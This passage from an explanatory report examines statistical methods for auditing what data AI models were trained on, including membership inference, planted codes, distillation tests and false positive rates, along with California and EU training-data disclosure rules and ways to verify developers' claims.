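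Maini and colleagues assume that the two groups come from the same distribution, that the unpublished group has stayed private, and that the auditor can measure the model's loss. They imagine that a court or another trusted party would obtain the loss from the company. Later work tries to remove the third assumption. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed collection and measures how much its answers on the rest change. It reports good results on models reached through an API, but the auditor still has to know how much the answers would change for text the model had never seen. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without probabilities, except when the company used less than half of the collection.

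Zhang and colleagues object to the first assumption because editors usually improve an article before publication, which may make the published version easier for a model to predict. They also raise a deeper problem, which persists even if the author chooses the published version at random. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A company then trains a model on the web but removes every excerpt from the books. The model will still predict the books' text better with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries. Rowling would wrongly conclude that the company used the books. To measure the real false positive rate, someone would have to rewrite every mention of Harry Potter on the web and train the model again.

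Claude's answers, which also circulate on the web, raise the same problem for distillation tests.

### Randomly planted records

Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference when the data owner has planted something random. A newspaper could draw a nine-digit code for each article and hide it in the web page, where only automated programs are likely to read it. Later it measures the model's loss on the real code and on other codes that it could have drawn but never published. If the real code has one of the k lowest losses among all possible codes X, the newspaper reports that the company used the page. The false positive rate is then

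FPR ≤ k/|X|.

At most k codes can rank in the first k places, whatever the model. If the company didn't use the page, the newspaper's random draw of the code had no influence on the model, so the real code is no more likely than any other to be among them. With 1,000 possible codes and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The newspaper needs no comparison models because the randomness comes from its own draw. Watermarks in a teacher model's answers use the same idea.

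The low false positive rate is guaranteed only if the newspaper drew the code at random and no other pages repeat it. Even then, the test may miss pages that were used in training, because the company may have stripped hidden text beforehand or the model may not have memorized a code that appeared only once.

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as proof of training. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce several sentences of an article, and a huge number of other continuations were equally plausible, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A newspaper can use this method to show that a model was trained on its articles, but it does not help someone who wants to know the share of women in a dataset.

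Some training runs contain a random element that nobody had to plant, because developers usually shuffle their data. Models also memorize late examples slightly better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the original model's training examples, then correlates those probabilities with the order in which the original was trained on them. An unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with that order, even if its developer used the same texts. Among more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, all but six gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less.

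The test needs the original developer's ordered data. These experiments covered models built from the original's weights, so they don't show whether traces of the order would remain in a student model trained only on a teacher's answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

### Correcting for differences

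Two frameworks from 2026 are meant for auditors who have planted nothing. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, start with records known to be in the training data and records known not to be. They first estimate, from each record's content alone, the probability π that it is a member. A correct guess about a record whose date gives it away should count for little, so one version of their method keeps each guess only with probability

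b = exp(−|log(π/(1 − π))|).

If π is 0.5, the content reveals nothing and the method keeps every guess. At 0.8 it keeps one guess in four, and at 0.99 about one in a hundred. The correct guesses that remain are evidence that the model itself reveals who was in the data.

This works only if the known members and non-members overlap in content. If all the members are books from before 2020 and all the non-members are from after 2023, content alone is enough to tell them apart, and no correction can help. The estimates of π must also not understate how well content predicts membership. Cebere and colleagues point out that a sceptic can refute these estimates by building a better predictor, but nobody can prove them correct. Their method also doesn't answer the newspaper's question, because it measures how much a model leaks about records whose membership is already known.

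In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) test disputed documents by scoring each one and ranking it among known non-members, which gives a p-value. Chen and Du's distillation test gets its p-value the same way, but uses independent models instead of documents for comparison. The p-value for a document is valid if the disputed documents that the company didn't use are exchangeable with the comparison documents, meaning that swapping them would not change the distribution of scores. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure of size δ from this condition adds at most δ to the false positive rate. This bound is reassuring only if δ is small, and an auditor of a closed model can't measure δ directly.

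In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned a model on medical questions and answers and allowed 10% of the flagged records to be wrong on average. When they made the comparison set unrepresentative by adding more long answers, the share of wrong flags rose above 10% in collections where few records were in the training data. With a representative comparison set, the method found over 90% of the medical records when most of the collection was in the training data. It found only about 11% to 13% of the scientific papers used in pretraining, even when every paper in the collection was in the training data.

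The framework avoids the problem in Zhang and colleagues' extreme example if the disputed article counts as a random draw from the same population as the comparison articles. A newspaper that picks the article with the most suspicious result hasn't made a random draw.

### Comparison models for ratios and teachers

The same argument applies to aggregate properties, but the missing comparison model is different for each claim.

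| Claim | Comparison model | Possible random element |
|---|---|---|
| The company trained on this article | The same model, trained without the article | A hidden code in the article |
| Women make up under 30% of the fine-tuning records | Models fine-tuned in the same way on records with 30% women or more | Codes in records, if the supplier plants them before training |
| The company used synthetic text | The same model, trained only on human text | A watermark, if the generator has one |
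| The company trained on a rival's answers | The same model, trained on everything except those answers | The rival's watermark key |

Removing one article leaves a single, well-defined alternative dataset, but there are many ways to change a ratio. Suppose a company has 3,000 records from women and 7,000 from men. It could reach 50% women by replacing 2,000 men's records with women's, deleting 4,000 men's records or adding 4,000 from women. The resulting datasets differ in size and content, and the company could also repeat some records more often than others. An auditor can therefore state a false positive rate only for a specified range of datasets and training methods.

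The third premise is weaker for fine-tuning, however. An auditor who knows the base model and the training settings, and has similar records, can produce dozens of comparison models, as in the experiments on patient dialogues. The premise holds in full for the pretraining data of a leading model.

A supplier could also plant random codes in its data. A hospital that licenses its dialogues to an AI company might hide codes in 1,000 women's records and 1,000 men's. If the model later recognised 40 of the women's codes and 80 of the men's, the company probably used fewer of the women's records or repeated them less often. The hospital would still know nothing about the share of women in data from other suppliers. An auditor who arrives after training can't use this method.

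Some auditors have only datasets that they know the company didn't use. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this situation, for models that make predictions from tables. The test estimates the normal range of the model's responses to such datasets, and flags a disputed dataset if the model's responses to it fall outside that range. This could also happen because the disputed dataset is unusual in some other way, so the known datasets need to be as varied as the data the auditor wants to test.

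The choice of comparison data can reverse a result. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned a model on paraphrases of real patient dialogues and used dialogues written by ChatGPT as the comparison data (non-members). On a membership score where lower values suggest that the model was trained on the text, the real dialogues averaged 0.411 and ChatGPT's averaged 0.115. A company that had used the patients' data would have passed this test, apparently because ChatGPT's text is simpler and easier to predict.

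Their own test needs only the model's answers. It compares the vocabulary and meaning of those answers with those of whole datasets. The null hypothesis is that the model learned only from an independent source. If the auditor uses ChatGPT's dialogues to represent that source, a company that had lawfully used another clinic's real dialogues might look guilty. The auditor should therefore include such dialogues in the comparison.

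### How often a positive result is right

The false positive rate matters so much because most models an auditor might test were probably not trained on the data in question. The probability-based test in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* identified the teacher of 13 of 19 students (68%). When the researchers removed the correct teacher from the candidates, the test produced no false positives, with the threshold set on students of the same teachers.

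A test that makes no false calls in 19 cases could still have a false positive rate of about 15%. If the rate is f, the probability of no false calls in 19 independent cases is (1 − f)¹⁹, which is 5% when f is 14.6%.

Suppose that one commercial model in ten is distilled from a candidate teacher. If d is the detection rate and q the share of distilled models, a positive result is right with probability

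qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

Among 1,000 models, 100 are distilled and the test detects 68 of them. The number of false accusations among the other 900 depends on f:

| False positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Chance that an accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 9 | 88% |
| 15% | 68 | 131 | 34% |
| 26% | 68 | 237 | 22% |

The last row uses the false-call rate that Rawat and colleagues measured for unfamiliar teachers, five in 19. Nobody has measured the rate for models with no teacher. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to test about 300 such models and make no false calls.

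Other evidence can make up for a weak test. If account records already indicated a 50% chance that a company had trained on a rival's answers, a positive result would be right 82% of the time even with a 15% false positive rate. The auditor has to judge those records before seeing the test result, or the same suspicion will be counted twice.

### Testing many properties and reporting one

All these figures assume that the auditor runs one test and reports the result whatever it is. Suppose instead that an auditor checks a model trained on unskewed data for 20 kinds of skew, such as by sex, age, region or illness, and each test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the auditor reported only the positive test, readers would think the risk was 5%. The same problem arises when an auditor tries several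 prompts or thresholds and keeps the most striking result, or when 20 groups test the same company and only the one with a finding publishes.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall false-positive risk of 5%, each p-value would have to be at most 0.0025. Rawat and colleagues apply an equivalent correction for choosing the best of several teachers, by multiplying the p-value by the number of remaining candidates. Their correction doesn't account for an auditor who tests 30 companies and names one.

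Niu and colleagues use a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to produce a list of suspicious documents. It limits the expected share of false entries in the list. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ (r/m)·q,

and reports it along with all smaller ones. With 20 tests and q = 10%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.008, 0.014 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.1, the auditor reports three findings. The Bonferroni correction would allow none. A list in which one entry in ten may be wrong is useful for deciding which records to demand from a company, but a public accusation about a single property needs the stricter threshold.

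Neither correction can fix p-values based on unsuitable comparisons, and both increase the number of comparison models an auditor needs. In Chen and Du's test, for example, reaching a p-value of 0.0025 would take at least 399 independent models instead of 50. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore choose one or two properties and record them before querying the model.

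## Checking training-data disclosures required in California and the European Union

An auditor who has to choose a property in advance could take it from the company's description of its training data. The European Union has required such descriptions for new general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California has required them for generative AI systems since January 2026. If an outside test contradicted a company's description, regulators would have a reason to investigate, but most published descriptions are too vague to check this way.

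### What developers have to publish

California's AB 2013, whose main requirements are in *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data online before offering Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update to one, even for free. The law covers systems released since 2022, with a few exceptions for uses such as national defence. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that it may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model.

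The EU's AI Act requires a public summary that follows a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one.

| Topic | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the most heavily scraped 10% of web domains; general descriptions of most private data |
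| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three bands for each medium |
| Personal data | Whether the datasets include any | Whether the developer used data from its own users; otherwise only general descriptions |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Whether the developer used any, and which models produced it |
| Demographic make-up | Nothing specific | A description, where readily available, relevant and practicable |
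| Dates | Collection period and first use | Latest collection date and crawling period |

Neither law requires developers to state the share of women, synthetic text or any single source in their training data. The European Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. The size bands are also wide. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one company in it could have 10,000 times as much text as another.

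The laws differ most on whether developers must name teacher models. California doesn't require it. In the EU, a developer that generates synthetic data for training must name any general-purpose models on the market that it used to do so, and the Commission explicitly mentions distillation. If Moonshot offers Kimi K3 in the EU and trained it on answers it had collected from Claude, it would have to name Claude but wouldn't have to disclose the number of answers.

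This duty covers only synthetic data that the developer created or had others create for it. Claude's answers in a public dataset or on scraped web pages belong under other headings, where the developer doesn't have to name Claude. Data that a model cleaned or captioned doesn't count as synthetic, and the template doesn't make clear whether a whole article rephrased by a model does.

### Enforcement

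Section 3111 sets no penalty. A state assembly committee expected enforcement under California's Unfair Competition Law, as Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

The EU's rules are stronger than California's. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information, and a company can also be fined for giving misleading answers.

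The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission says it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

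Many summaries are missing or lack detail. Trinity College Dublin's AIAL project *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The summaries it had graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received a C or C+ for transparency, on a scale from A+ to F. The French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative received an A or A+ for some of theirs, but both build models on openly available data and have less to keep secret.

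### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in under 300 words. OpenAI confirms that it uses synthetic data and writes that "some of our data may include personal information". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), also written for California, is slightly more specific. It mentions "synthetic distilled data", which means some of the data came from a teacher model. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston suspects that AI wrote Anthropic's Californian disclosure, based on its style, and doubts that the large developers take the law seriously.

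The European summaries contain more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and "specialized internal and third-party models" as sources of synthetic data, but doesn't name the third parties. Under demographic and similar characteristics, it says only that the data are meant to provide "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage".

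Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only kinds of models, such as "large language models (LLM)", in the space for the names of models on the market. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family and adds that the company "may use" versions of internal models. All three companies describe kinds of websites in the template's space for a list of domain names.

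Some inconsistencies are visible from reading the documents alone. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its European summary gives a crawling period that starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. OpenAI may have included older material collected by others. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for the Gemini 3 Pro family, yet lists synthetic data from publicly available Gemini 3 models, which reached the EU market in November 2025. Google could have trained later models in the family on output from earlier ones, but then January 2025 can't be the latest collection date for the whole family.

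### Which statements an outside test could contradict

A test can contradict a statement only if the statement rules something out. "The data may include synthetic text" is true whether the share is 0%, 50% or 100%. Answering "yes" when asked whether the data includes synthetic text is almost as hard to contradict, because an auditor would have to show that trillions of tokens contain none.

A plain "no" is easier to challenge. If a developer denied using personal information, an auditor could try to make the model reproduce a real person's private address. Extracting long passages from a recent novel would contradict a claim that all the data were in the public domain. Extraction is weaker evidence about where the data came from, because the model may have learned the novel from a website that quoted it. If a list of sources begins with "including", finding an unlisted source would not contradict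 it.

If a developer denied using synthetic data, the denial would be harder to contradict. The tests for synthetic text are unproven on large language models, and any positive result, even a matching watermark, could come from chatbot output on scraped web pages. The answer about synthetic data in the European disclosure doesn't cover such output.

The names of teacher models are more specific, but OpenAI's list is open-ended. If an auditor found strong signs that GPT-6 Astra had learned from Claude, the phrase "third-party models" would cover that, so the finding would suggest that OpenAI had left out a required name rather than made a false statement. A text-only test also couldn't check whether OpenAI had used GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.4, because such tests fail on closely related models. Anthropic's answer names no model that a test could confirm or rule out.

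Outsiders have practically no way to test the stated size of the training data. A published tokenizer can help them check which languages the data includes, if the company built it for the model in question. Anthropic mentions Basque and Breton, but it doesn't publish its current tokenizer, and even a little Breton text would make the statement true. None of the three companies gives a demographic figure, so outsiders can't use the methods for estimating the share of women to check these disclosures.

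Dates are the most testable item. An auditor could write 100 multiple-choice questions about sports results and other unpredictable events after the stated collection date, each with four possible answers. A model without that information should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 40 or more right by guessing is

P(X ≥ 40) = Σₖ₌₄₀¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) · 0.25ᵏ · 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0007.

This test needs no comparison model, because nobody could have known the outcomes of the events in advance. Those outcomes work like the randomly planted codes in membership inference. The auditor has to switch off web search and check that no hidden instructions supply recent news. A high score would show that the stated date is too early. The date could still be wrong if the score is low, since a model can easily fail to recall recent events that were in its data.

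### The dispute over secrecy

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to block California's AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Legal experts worry that a ruling could also undermine other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

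xAI argues that the law violates its freedom of speech and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. The second point has some force. If a developer spent millions finding out that a few obscure archives improve a model's reasoning, a competitor could save that money by reading the list. Training data may also contain personal details or licensed works that the developer has no right to publish.

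California replies that it requires only high-level descriptions, and that these help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. But a summary as general as OpenAI's, though it reveals few trade secrets, gives readers almost no help in tracing a bias.

Several AI researchers and two organisations told the appeals court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material or the answers to tests used to measure a model's ability. A company could then advertise a high test score that its model achieved partly by memorising the answers.

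Confidential inspection would address most of xAI's concern about rivals while letting an auditor check exact figures. But it wouldn't satisfy the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, which argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs more information. Users would have to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### Inspecting a random sample

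A confidential inspection could work as follows:

1. The developer numbers all its training records and gives the auditor a hash of the complete list. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The auditor then draws random numbers and asks for the corresponding records.
3. The auditor reads them on the developer's premises and takes away only the totals.

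The hash prevents the developer from replacing records after learning which ones the auditor wants. If 300 of 1,000 sampled records concern women, the share in the full list is 30%, give or take 2.8 percentage points. At one minute per record, labelling the sample takes about 17 hours. No method that works from a chatbot's answers comes close to being this reliable for so little work.

A sample can miss rare material. If a sample of 3,000 documents contains none from a particular source, the auditor can be 95% confident that the source makes up less than 0.1% of all the documents. But in a collection of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% could be 10 billion tokens, and about 1,000 answers from a teacher model were enough to improve small student models. An auditor looking for distillation should therefore sample the fine-tuning data separately.

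A dishonest developer could leave records off the list before calculating the hash. If it trained on 3,000 records from women and 7,000 from men but left 4,000 of the men's records off the list, the auditor would find that 50% of the records came from women instead of 30%. The developer could also label generated text as human writing, which a reader might not notice. Even a complete list doesn't show how often the developer repeated each record in training.

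### Checking the training logs

A training log records which examples the developer used, in what order and how often, so it would reveal the kind of rebalancing that misled the auditor of Company B. An auditor can identify the teacher model from the developer's bills from other AI companies and from the programs that generated the synthetic data. If the teacher model's owner agrees, the auditor can compare these records with the owner's account logs.

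The auditor can check the log's overall size against the computing power used. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and the log lists 8 trillion tokens. Training should have taken about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the data centre's records point to 6 × 10²⁴, about 2 trillion tokens may be missing from the log. This check is far too coarse to reveal a few thousand missing answers.

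Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways to verify that a log belongs to the finished model. The developer hands over the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A model is temporarily better at predicting examples it has just learned from. If a saved copy is no better at predicting the examples that the log lists immediately before it, the log is probably false. The developer must also commit in advance to the random seed, a number that determines the order of the data. This makes it harder to construct a false log from carefully chosen batches, as Thudi and colleagues did.

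The auditor can also repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. If training cost $100 million and the developer saved 1,000 copies at equal intervals, repeating ten of the intervals would cost about $1 million. With a share f of the intervals falsified and k chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

An auditor who repeats ten randomly chosen training intervals has a 65% chance of including a falsified one if the developer falsified 10% of them, but only a 10% chance if it falsified 1%. Distillation can happen in a short final stage, so the auditor should always repeat that stage as well. Runs on different hardware differ slightly, which complicates the comparison. The auditor also needs access to the training data itself, which developers are especially reluctant to give.

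### Certifying a total without showing the data

Cryptography can let a developer prove a ratio without showing anyone the records. The attestation scheme by Duddu and colleagues uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. In a simple version, the developer codes each woman's record as 1 and each man's as 0. The developer then splits each code into two random-looking numbers whose sum ends in 01 for a woman or 00 for a man, and sends one number to each of two servers.

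| Record | Code | Server A receives | Server B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Man | 0 | 81 | 19 |
| Woman | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| Total (last two digits) | 2 | 30 | 72 |

Adding 30 and 72 gives 102, whose last two digits are 02, so two of the records are women's. Neither server's numbers reveal which records those are unless they are combined with the other's. Real systems use much larger numbers.

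A correct count doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the counted records. The servers must therefore also carry out or check the training without seeing the data, which takes far more computing power than ordinary training. This may be practical for a small credit classifier, but not for a leading language model. Duddu and colleagues reduce the computation by running a property inference test first and using the cryptographic check only if the model doesn't pass.

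Secure hardware would be cheaper to run. A chip with a protected area can sign a certificate stating that a particular program processed data with a particular hash and produced a particular model. A second certified program could count the women in the same data. The developer has to set this up on every machine involved before training, so the method can't certify existing models. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

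Both methods can guarantee that the calculation is correct, but not that the records are accurate. If the developer codes 2,000 men as women, the certified ratio will be wrong. If it buys a rival model's answers from a vendor who says people wrote them, the certified share of synthetic text will be too low, even though the developer acted in good faith. The auditor still needs to check a sample of the records and trace where they came from.

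### Choosing which companies to inspect

No regulator can inspect every model this closely, but outside tests can help it choose which ones to inspect. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test with the highest false positive rate flagged 68 of the 100 distilled models, but also 237 others. That is far too unreliable for public accusations, but it is still useful for choosing inspections. Inspecting all 305 flagged models would uncover 68 distilled models, compared with about 31 if the regulator chose 305 models at random. The regulator should also inspect a random selection of the models that passed, since the other 32 distilled models are among them.

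Inspectors can also use the type of warning sign to decide which records to request. After a positive distillation test, they should start with records from the final stage of training, bills from other AI companies and the programs that generated data. If a medical chatbot invents far more men than women, a random sample of its fine-tuning dialogues would show whether the data are skewed or the imbalance has another cause. The Commission could ask for such records under the AI Act. Section 3111 gives California no comparable power to inspect data, so the state would probably have to obtain the records through an investigation or lawsuit under another law.
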